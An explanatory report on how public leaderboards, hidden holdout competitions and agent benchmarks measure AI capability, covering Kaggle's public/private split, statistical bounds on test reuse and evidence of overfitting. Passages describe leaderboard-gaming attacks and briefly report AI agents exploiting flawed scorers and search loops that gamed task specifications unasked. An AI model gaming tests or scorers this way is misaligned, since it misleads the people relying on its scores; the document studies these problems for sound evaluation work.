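# Hidden Holdout Competitions and Public Leaderboards as Evidence of AI Agent Capability

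## How public leaderboards and hidden holdout competitions work

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. The definition in *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a research community adopt the tasks and rule as its common framework for comparing methods. A leaderboard ranks the entrants, usually by each one's best score.

Benchmarks for AI agents follow the same pattern with longer tasks. An agent is an AI model that, together with the software around it, takes many steps and uses tools to finish a task, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a flight. That software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together, so a developer can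 move up a leaderboard without changing the model.

A benchmark score is useful mainly for predicting performance on tasks outside the benchmark. Real capability here means performance on tasks of the same kind that nobody tuned the system for. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this statistically by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. Capability is the average score over that population, which the benchmark score estimates. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose a stricter standard for generative AI, that no test task may closely resemble anything the system was exposed to in training or development. All of them have worked at Kaggle, the company whose competitions they recommend.

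In the classic version of those competitions, entrants see the test cases but not the answers that decide the final ranking. A stricter version, the hidden holdout competition, also hides the test cases used for the final ranking. (A holdout is test data that developers keep out of training and use to measure performance.) Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that the site had 13.3 million registered users by May 2023.

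### A Kaggle competition, step by step

In a Kaggle competition, an organisation with a prediction problem supplies the data and fixes the scoring rule. Entrants receive a training set with the right answers and a test set without them. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part and shuffles the two together, so that entrants should not know which case belongs to which. Each entry is a file of predictions for the whole test set. The server scores both parts at once but shows only the public score, which sets the entrant's place on the leaderboard while the contest runs.

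In 2025, the European Space Agency held a Kaggle contest in which entrants had to reconstruct 45 hidden signals that the organisers had planted in forecasting models for satellite data. The organisers used 33% of the signals for the public score and 67% for the private score, and allowed three submissions a day for three months (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*). A team that used every submission could therefore see about 280 public scores, each based on about 15 signals.

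Competitions cap daily submissions because entrants can use the feedback from each score to design their next entry. The entry then depends on the data that will score it, and the public score is no longer an unbiased estimate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which proposes a leaderboard more resistant to this problem, reports that Kaggle mainly restricts how often people may resubmit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see. The rules also have to stop entrants from getting around the cap. For example, the rules for a contest for the trading firm Optiver, given on HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* page, forbid second accounts and count merging teams' past submissions together. Even with a cap, repeated submissions can improve an entrant's public rank. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes an entrant who programmed a computer to submit slightly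 altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed. A lucky score put him first on the public leaderboard, but he finished seventh on the private one.

Before the deadline, each entrant picks the entries that will count, usually two, without having seen any private scores. The organisers of a contest on Hugging Face, another hosting platform, had planned to let people choose after seeing the private leaderboard, but they withdrew the plan in a notice headed *ANNOUNCEMENT* because it would have favoured whoever had submitted the most varied entries. In a contest on the platform DrivenData, however, a moderator explained in the forum thread *Increase submissions limit* that each entrant's best private score among all submissions would count automatically. Under that rule, teams that submit more entries have more chances of a lucky private score.

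After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which alone determine the winner. Kaggle's users call the resulting change in ranks the shake-up. Roelofs and colleagues warn against treating a big shake-up as proof that the public leaders had overfitted, because when many teams have nearly equal scores, tiny random differences can reorder them.

In the classic format described above, entrants can see the private test cases but not their answers. Kaggle's code competitions are stricter. Entrants submit a program, which Kaggle runs on an isolated machine without network access, so the test cases stay hidden too. Some hosts use data that does not yet exist at the deadline. Optiver, for example, judged entries on market data from the three months after training ended.

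### An agent benchmark with everything published

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has none of these safeguards. It consists of 500 tasks, each a bug report from a popular Python project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The grader runs the project's own tests, and a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The bug reports, the tests and the original human fixes are all public. A developer can run the whole benchmark in-house as often as its budget allows, adjust the harness after reading the record of each failure, and publish the best score. No organiser counts the attempts or tests the agent on a second set of tasks afterwards. Wohnig and colleagues complain that teams may train on test sets or report results selectively, "often within current norms".

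Developers also have some choice of scoring rule. Anthropic describes two common measures, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. With three attempts, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts would score 98% on the first measure and 42% on the second. Leaderboard scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if they use the same measure.

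Publishing a test lets outsiders repeat a result, find faulty tasks and compare a new system with old ones on equal terms. Sculley and colleagues credit shared public test sets with much of the rapid progress in computer vision, but they conclude that no published, static benchmark can withstand leakage. Wohnig and colleagues caution that whoever holds a private test controls access, updates and scoring, and outsiders have to take the result on trust.

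Commercial models make secrecy harder still. A company that sells access to a model rarely gives an organiser the model itself, so the organiser has to send the tasks to the company's computers. Tasks sent this way are usually called a semi-private set, while a private set never leaves the organiser's control. The organiser of a semi-private set has to trust the company not to store the tasks, and every employee who handles them to follow the rules. Sculley and colleagues advise treating any test as leaked once someone sends it over a network. A contest that follows their advice can rank only systems the organiser can run offline, which excludes many of the strongest models.

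Some agent benchmarks borrow from the competition format. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests and compares their results with the human entrants' private scores, because its developers found that Kaggle entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard. However, the contests are old and public.

### How much a score varies by chance

Even a perfectly honest score is uncertain, because a different draw of tasks would have given a different result. If an agent solves a proportion p of all tasks of a kind, its score on n independently drawn tasks will typically miss p by about one standard error:

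SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 15 percentage points for 11 tasks, 4.6 points for 120 tasks and 0.5 points for 10,000 tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so a score of 50% on 120 tasks is compatible with true rates from about 41% to 59%.

The difference between a public and a private score includes sampling error from both. For two separate sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. An agent whose true success rate is 50% on both sets would score at least ten points lower on the private set about 6% of the time, even without overfitting. The two scores can also differ greatly in precision. One Kaggle image recognition contest had 300 public and 9,700 private images, so the standard errors were at most 2.9 and 0.5 points, respectively.

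The formula understates uncertainty on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks it did so less often. An agent that solves 11 tasks out of 11 gets a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty about its ability. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 74% to 100%.

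Related tasks widen the error further. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Agent benchmarks that take several tasks from one software project probably have the same problem. Inconsistency between runs adds more error. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running every task many times averages out that inconsistency, but not the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance, and only adding tasks reduces the rest.

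### Why a public score can exceed performance on new tasks

Public scores tend to be too high. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because it raises a single score as often as it lowers it. There are six more specific reasons, and hiding the tasks helps with some of them much more than with others.

Suppose twenty developers each enter an agent that has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The standard error is 5 points, and the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. On new tasks, that agent would average 50%. This selection bias arises even if nobody has tuned anything. Retesting an already chosen entry on a hidden set gives a score without the luck that helped it lead the public leaderboard. But if the organiser picks the winner by the highest of twenty private scores, that score is inflated too.

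Adaptive overfitting requires feedback from the test set. Suppose a developer tries a new instruction in the harness every evening and keeps it if the score on the same 50 tasks goes up. After three months, the agent's score on those tasks has risen from 50% to 64%, but it scores only 54% on new tasks. Some of the changes made the agent better in general, while the rest helped only on those 50 tasks. This ten-point difference is the adaptivity gap, the difference between the score on a reused test set and the expected score on new data from the same source. Hiding the holdout tasks and their scores until the end prevents developers from tuning their agents to them. The public score stays inflated, as Blum and Hardt note of Kaggle's public/private split, but it no longer decides the ranking. In one contest, ARC Prize ranked agents on private games and reserved the right to reject any agent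 it believed was overfit to the public games.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's answers during training. For example, if a benchmark uses old software faults whose repairs have been on the web for years, a model could reproduce those repairs from memory yet fail on a fault reported last week. Sculley and colleagues say that every major language model they had tested knew the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets in detail. Organisers can address contamination directly by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. Hiding a test set assembled from old public material does not solve the problem, because models may have already trained on that material. A semi-private set is at some risk of exposure each time a company's model takes the test.

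A company can also prepare for a type of task without seeing any test items. Suppose it notices that a benchmark consists of repairs to Python web software, pays programmers to write ten thousand similar exercises and trains its model on them. The public score rises from 40% to 70%, and the model would also score 70% on hidden tasks of the same type. Whether this domain-specific targeting counts as inflation depends on what people take the score to measure. The 70% figure is accurate for repairing Python web software but much too high for programming in general, where the agent may still be at 40%. Hiding the individual tasks doesn't prevent this. The organiser would also have to keep the type of task secret, or change it.

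A separate problem is that a flawed scorer can give credit for work the agent has not done. For example, if a task asks for a faster version of a program and the scorer checks the running time but not the output, an agent can get full marks by returning a program that does nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, includes a real case in which an empty submission earned the maximum score. Keeping the scoring code secret makes a flaw harder to find, but an agent that finds one by chance will benefit from it on hidden tasks too. Scorers can also fail agents that did the work competently. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, whose tests expected a file in a location that the instructions never gave.

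Finally, an agent may score lower on the private set because the public tasks are easier. If an organiser publishes a hundred puzzles and then writes a hundred harder ones for the private set, an agent that has seen neither set might score 70% on the public puzzles and 50% on the private ones, a drop that looks exactly like overfitting. Randomly dividing a single pool of tasks can prevent this form of distribution shift (a difference in kind or difficulty between two sets of tasks), but keeping the private tasks secret can't. Roelofs and colleagues value Kaggle's data because most of its contests split their test sets randomly. However, hosts choose how to divide the tasks, and they may have good reasons to make the private set harder.

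Adaptive overfitting, contamination of the public tasks, unequal difficulty and chance can all contribute to the difference between an agent's public and private scores. Targeting the benchmark and a faulty scorer can raise both scores together, so an agent with the same public and private score may still be much less capable than a reader would infer from either one.

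## What statistical theory proves about reusing a test set

Statistical theory covers two of these sources of inflation in detail, the selection bias of the best score and adaptive overfitting. If developers finish their systems before the organiser draws the test tasks, the possible error grows very slowly with the number of entries. It can grow much faster once developers can see scores and respond to them, and most of the theory concerns how an organiser can slow that growth.

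### Systems fixed in advance

The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to fall from its expected value. For one system tested on n tasks, the probability that the score misses the true success rate by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For k systems, the probability that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most k times as large, because the chance that any of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This second step is the union bound. Together they give

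P(at least one score misses by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

If the organiser accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the margin that covers all k scores at once is

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

The margin grows slowly with the number of systems, which appears only inside the logarithm. On 120 tasks with δ at 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points for one system, 19 for 100 systems and 23 for 10,000. No other method of estimation can improve much on this, because Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error in estimating the best system's success rate is at least of order √(log(k)/n), even when no submission depends on earlier scores.

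The margin limits the error from bad luck, while selection bias is the average amount by which the best score exceeds the true success rate. If k equally good systems make independent errors, this bias equals the standard error times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 systems, that maximum is about 2.5. At a true rate of 50% on 120 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the leader should score about 61%, or 11 points too high. The expected maximum rises slowly with the number of systems, from 1.9 for 20 to 3.2 for 1,000.

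Real entries seldom make independent errors. Agents built on the same model tend to fail the same tasks, so a lucky draw of tasks raises all their scores together without favoring any of them. Only the part of the error that differs between systems can affect which one ranks first. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 would cut the 11 points to about 5. In a Kaggle contest on photo quality, Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private test set in half at random and found that the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose or fell together. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) lists similarity between entries among the explanations for why heavily reused benchmarks have stayed informative.

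### Entries that depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the system is fixed and the tasks are drawn at random. This assumption fails when a developer sees one score before designing the next entry. A different draw of tasks would have produced a different score, which might have led the developer to build something else, so the new entry depends partly on the test set. In the extreme case, an entry that contains the answers to the test tasks scores 100% on them, regardless of how it would do on others.

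The union bound still works if it covers every entry the developer might have submitted under every possible sequence of scores. A test of n pass/fail tasks has n + 1 possible scores, so there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) candidates for the kth entry alone. The logarithm of that number is roughly k log n, so the margin grows as √(k log(n)/n) instead of √(log(k)/n). For 100 entries on 1,000 tasks, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

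A pessimistic calculation like this might simply be too cautious. Blum and Hardt showed that it isn't, at least in the worst case, by describing an attack that pushes a public score up by an amount of order √(k/n) without any knowledge of the subject. The test consists of n yes/no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
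2. Keep the lists that scored above half, and reverse every answer in those that scored below half.
3. Take the majority answer to each question across the k lists, and submit the result.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists. The code that accompanies Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reverses them instead, so it uses all k lists.

The expected gain follows from a short calculation. A random list scores half on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). A normal variable lies √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean on average, so after the second step a list scores about ½ + 1/√(2πn). For 1,000 questions that is 51.3%. On any one question, each of the k lists therefore has a 51.3% chance of being right. If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the total for a question has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of about √k. The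 majority is right whenever the total is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

public accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the public accuracy is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. A thousand random lists would raise it to 79%. On new questions the final entry still gets 50%, because nothing in it bears on them. An attacker who discarded the low-scoring lists would reach about 57% with 100 submissions.

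Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which counted for the public score. The final entry did far better than chance on the public labels but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are public. Publishing fewer digits would help only if scores were rounded more coarsely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle at the time gave scores to five decimal places.

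Agent tasks are harder to attack in this way, because a random answer to a programming task almost always fails. Even on multiple-choice tests, according to earlier work that Bertran and colleagues summarise, an attacker can create less bias when there are more possible answers. But the attack needs only varied entries and feedback on each one, and there are other ways to vary the entries.

### The Ladder

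The attack works because each score, however unremarkable, reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as two percentage points, and treats each entry as follows:

1. Compute the entry's score on the test set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
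3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

The Ladder is designed to keep the published best score close to the true success rate of the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt call the largest gap between the two the "leaderboard error". The Ladder gives no estimate for entries that fall short, which is a loss to their developers but not to someone who wants to know how good the leader is.

The proof counts how many different histories a developer could see. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published best can rise only about 1/η times. To describe everything the developer has learnt after k entries, it is enough to list which entries raised the best score and what the new scores were. That takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits, and each history leads to a single next entry, so the union bound has far fewer entries to cover than before. The resulting error is about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), to which the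 step size and rounding add roughly η. A smaller step makes the first term larger and the second smaller. They balance when η³ is about log(kn)/n, so with high probability

leaderboard error ≤ O((log(kn)/n)^(1/3))

The error bound again depends on the number of entries only through its logarithm, even if a developer adapts in the most harmful way possible. But the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many when systems are fixed in advance.

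A fixed step is awkward in practice, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step itself. An entry must beat the leader by at least one standard error of the difference between their scores on the same tasks. If two agents got different results on a fifth of 120 tasks, one standard error would be about four percentage points, so the challenger would have to solve five more tasks than the leader. In the simulation with 4,000 public labels, this version kept the bias to about what one would expect from the best of k random lists. On 1,785 real entries from the photo contest, it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Unlike the basic Ladder, it has no proven guarantee, and Blum and Hardt call its significance test mainly heuristic.

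They also suggest that many developers follow the Ladder without knowing it. If developers use the test set only to check whether a new system is clearly better than the last one, they ignore the small differences that the attack exploits. This may be one reason Roelofs and colleagues found little adaptive overfitting on Kaggle.

To test how much a developer loses by getting so little feedback, Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude build machine learning models for eight datasets. In one condition the agents saw a numerical validation score for each model, and in another they saw only whether it had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents that saw only a yes or no did as well on held-out data as those that saw scores, or slightly better. For a validation set of 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin was 2.4 points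 at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

### Thresholdout, the reusable holdout

A developer often wants to check many decisions along the way and not just the final score, for example whether each of several hundred measurements really helps to predict an outcome. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The developer can study a training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. Each query asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout handles it in four steps:

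1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training average.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

As long as the developer's findings also hold on the holdout, the answers come from the training set and reveal only that the holdout gives roughly the same result. A query counts against the budget only when the developer has overfitted the training set and needs a correction. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can be exponential in the holdout size n if the number of corrections grows more slowly than n².

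The proof relies on differential privacy, a standard originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm meets the standard if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output only slightly, in the strictest version by a factor of at most e^ε for some small ε. The added noise gives Thresholdout this property, with the holdout items as the records. An entry overfits when it depends on the particular items in the test set. If no single item can noticeably affect the answers, an entry built from those answers can't depend much on any single item either. Thresholdout has a budget for corrections because each one uses up some of this protection.

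To show the difference in practice, Dwork and colleagues gave each example 10,000 random attributes and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The training set and the holdout had 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. This is an ordinary way to select variables, but the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, and only 50% on fresh data. When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier.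 The settings in both experiments were looser than the proof requires, so the results illustrate the method but don't test the guarantee.

An organiser using Thresholdout for agents would need public tasks that match the hidden ones. If agents scored ten points lower on the hidden tasks only because those tasks were harder, the gap between public and hidden scores would exceed the threshold on almost every query, and the queries would soon use up the budget even though nobody had overfitted.

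Restricting the answers further can let a holdout test many more hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes telling researchers only whether a hypothesis passed. The holdout can then reject exponentially many false hypotheses, as long as the researchers stop after confirming a few true ones. Thresholdout would run out of corrections much sooner for a researcher whose hypotheses were usually false.

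### Limits and later attacks

No algorithm can answer unlimited adaptive queries accurately. If the developer chooses every query in advance, simple averages over n records can accurately answer a number of queries nearly exponential in n. With adaptive queries, efficient algorithms can handle about n². Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that this is essentially the limit. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, had earlier proved a limit of about n³. Both proofs assume, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the construction, a hostile developer who knows the overall distribution uses queries to gradually identify which records the organiser holds, then queries a property on which those records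 are unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman also show that unlimited computing power doesn't help the organiser if each record has enough attributes. These limits don't apply to the Ladder because it guarantees an accurate figure only for the best entry.

The Ladder can be attacked too. An attacker who submits random lists soon learns nothing more, because the lists stop beating the best score by the required margin. But someone who knows the answers to an easy part of the test can get those questions wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few more with each entry, so that every new list has a fair chance of setting a record and earning feedback. Hardt used this idea to prove that no leaderboard can achieve an error below order n^(−1/3) if it publishes records close to the real test scores. His Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, which reduces the error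 to order n^(−2/5), apart from logarithms. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls from 4.6 to 2.5 points. In his simulations, noise of about three times the standard error of a random list's score neutralised most of the attack.

Leaderboards that publish several results for each system are harder to protect against overfitting. A reader may care about safety, cost or accuracy on one type of task, and a system without the highest average score can still be the best for that reader. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) extends the Ladder to leaderboards on which users can choose how to weight the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for a given accuracy still grows only with log k, where k is the number of entries. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the test size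 needed grows with √k, as it does for general adaptive queries. For 10,000 entries, log k is about 9 and √k is 100.

Allouah and Duchi also adapted the majority attack to language model benchmarks, where random answers would be useless. Each entry was a router that sent every question to one of two existing models at random. They scored the routers on archived results from four benchmarks, submitting 2,048 routers to one and 32,768 to each of the others, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard published the task-by-task results of any router that no earlier entry matched or beat on every task. The combined router then ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, averaged across the benchmarks. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the combined router still ranked first on those questions in 49% of trials.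 It never ranked first on the held-out questions.

Few developers would submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Bertran and colleagues offer some evidence that it seldom does. They condensed the strategies their agents had found into prompts of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave these to fresh agents that had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agents came close to the original result or beat it. A prompt that short has little room for quirks of a particular test set. When they instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents did overfit, and short prompts no longer reproduced their gains.

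But automation makes long sequences of adaptive entries much easier to produce. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes at a time to a machine learning program for 200 rounds, and tested every change on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With selection rules taken from existing self-improving systems and statistical methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Their own method, REUSE, reveals only which change it accepted, if any, and requires enough evidence to account for every sequence of decisions that could have led to that point. All the changes it accepted brought an improvement on the separate set, and the final programs were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

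### What the theory assumes, and what it implies for agent tests

These guarantees depend on the organiser drawing the test tasks independently from the same distribution as the tasks that matter. If several tasks come from one software project, the effective n is smaller than the number of tasks. If the private tasks are harder than the public ones, or if both differ from the work people want done, the bounds give no information about the size of the difference.

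The theory of adaptive reuse also assumes that developers learn about the test only through the scores. Contamination breaks this assumption. Bertran and colleagues point out that no limit on feedback could stop a model from using test data it memorised in training, and they recommend datasets collected after the model's training ended. The instructions can also leak information. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes search loops, run by frontier language models, that wrote programs to exploit the task specification they had been shown, though nobody had asked them to cheat. A Ladder on the official leaderboard would protect very little on a fully public agent benchmark, since developers can run the tests themselves.

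Domain-specific targeting and faulty scorers fall outside the theory for a different reason. Both can raise scores on new tasks of the same type as much as on the test, so there is no statistical error to bound.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theory gives only weak guarantees for tests as small as most agent benchmarks. The table applies the formulas above to several test sizes. The margins hold with 95% probability, and the last two columns assume a true success rate of 50% with independent errors.

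| Tasks | Margin for one fixed system (points) | Margin for 100 fixed systems (points) | Selection bias of the best of 100 (points) | Public accuracy after 100 random yes/no lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 64 | 37 | 99% |
| 50 | 19 | 29 | 18 | 87% |
| 120 | 12 | 19 | 11 | 77% |
| 500 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 53% |

If developers in a hidden holdout competition submit their final entries before anyone sees a private score, those entries count as fixed. This is the easy case, and the organiser needs no special algorithm. Adaptive overfitting to the private tasks disappears, but the margins and the selection bias in the table remain. The easy case lasts for only one contest, because if the organiser publishes the private scores and reuses the tasks the next year, the new entries can depend on those scores.

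The algorithms for reusing a test safely need far more tasks than agent benchmarks usually have. With the same formula and settings, the margins of 2.4 to 4.7 points that Bertran and colleagues got on 5,000 items grow to 8 to 15 points on 500 tasks and 15 to 30 points on 120. REUSE would be just as demanding. For example, an agent's new version might get a different result from the old one on 24 of 120 tasks. With one proposed change per round and a 5% risk of ever accepting a false improvement, the new version would have to win 19 of those 24 in the first round. By the fiftieth round, after five accepted changes, winning all 24 would not be enough.

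## What public and private scores on Kaggle show

Kaggle has the largest record of how much repeated submissions inflate scores in practice, because it stores both a public and a private score for every submission. Roelofs and colleagues analysed this record in 2019 and found little adaptive overfitting.

The study covered 120 classification contests. Each had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a scoring rule that at least ten contests used. Accuracy was the rule in 34 contests, and 40 used AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The other 46 each used one of three other rules.

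Roelofs and colleagues estimated the adaptivity gap for each submission by subtracting its private score from its public score. This estimate is less reliable if entrants also adapted their models to the private cases, which they could have done because they could see those cases, though not the answers. The researchers assume that this rarely had much effect.

### Three levels of analysis

The first level of analysis compares public and private accuracy across all the submissions in a contest. In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. One of these contests had more than 35,000 submissions. If entrants had mostly been overfitting, public accuracy would have kept rising in later submissions while private accuracy stalled.

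The second level covers only the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. In a contest for the insurer Allstate, which drew 24,532 submissions, this group had accuracies of around 55%, and its public scores were about one percentage point higher than its private scores. In a similarly popular speech recognition contest, the best submissions scored about a point higher on the private cases. Where Roelofs and colleagues saw possible overfitting among top submissions, it was typically under one point.

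The third level tests whether gaps of this size could be due to chance. The null model assumes the test set was split at random into public and private parts of the actual sizes. Given a submission's total number of mistakes, it calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the four largest accuracy contests, small probabilities were mostly more common than an even spread would produce. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions.

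Several things besides adaptive overfitting would produce this order. Selection bias alone widens the gap for the top 10%. All submissions in a contest also face the same split, so one unlucky split can give thousands of similar submissions a small p-value at once. Trivial differences can also be statistically significant when test sets are large. With Allstate's 59,657 public and 139,199 private cases, the standard error of the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, so even a half-point gap would count as significant. One peer reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues thought the fairest summary was that overfitting clearly exists but is mild.

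### The outliers

The average gap between public and private scores across a contest's submissions was usually between −2 and +2 points, and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests scored on accuracy had larger gaps. In their appendix, Roelofs and colleagues trace each of these to a small test set or a non-random split.

| Contest | Public cases | Private cases | Likely cause of the gap |
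|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Organisers assigned separate stretches of a time series to each part |
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, divided by person |
| Review sentiment (light version) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| KaKR machine learning month | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

Chance could plausibly explain the gaps in the last three contests. At 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on 90 and 210 cases has a standard error of five percentage points. Averaging over thousands of submissions barely reduces this error, because similar submissions gain or lose together from the same split. But chance should produce large gaps in either direction equally often, and public scores were higher in all five contests, so some overfitting may have occurred. A very small public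 set also makes it easier for entrants to work out which cases belong to it. However, Roelofs and colleagues found that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have widened it.

Contests with other scoring rules showed a similar pattern, although Kaggle's data did not allow error bars for them. Most of the outliers again had a flaw in the split between public and private test data. The organisers of a contest about school donations had apparently divided the projects by date. In several other contests, entrants knew which cases counted towards which score.

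Another reviewer objected to setting the non-random splits aside. In the brain-recording contest, dividing by person made sense because a useful decoder must work on people it was not trained on. A random split would have put recordings from the same people in both parts and made the decoders look better than they were. The reviewer added that, in their experience, adaptive overfitting is most harmful when the two parts are similar but not quite alike. The study does not measure that case, and it concludes that differences between datasets may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

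### Why the shake-up exaggerates overfitting

Near-ties can produce a large shake-up without any overfitting. Suppose 200 teams all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the public and private parts contain 5,000 cases each. If the teams' errors are independent, the standard error is 0.57 points, and nearly all scores fall between 78.5% and 81.5%. The private ranking is then unrelated to the public one, so the public leader is as likely to finish last as first. The average team moves 67 places, although its score changes by only 0.6 points.

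Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their measurements for this reason. They did compare their results by hand with an analysis of shake-ups that J. Trotman published on Kaggle in 2019, and the problem contests were mostly the same in both. So a large shake-up is a good reason to check the split, although it does not measure overfitting.

Bönisch and Losaria used scores instead of ranks, and their data runs into 2025. For each contest, they averaged the absolute difference between participants' public and private scores and divided it by the range of the public scores. The result was typically 5–10%, which they took as a sign that most entries generalise well. But chance errors don't cancel out when absolute differences are averaged. For the 200 equal teams in the example, the same formula gives about 20% without any overfitting. The range also depends on the worst entry, so one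 broken submission can widen it and make a contest look more stable than it was.

Bönisch and Losaria's extreme cases are more informative than the average. A 2021 contest on predicting a genetic marker from brain scans had only about 310 samples, and its leaderboard scores were hardly distinguishable from random guesses. In a later Optiver contest on the closing prices of Nasdaq stocks, public scores became nearly perfect, while private scores, which used market data from after the deadline, improved only slightly. Bönisch and Losaria mainly blame overfitting, but the market may also have changed.

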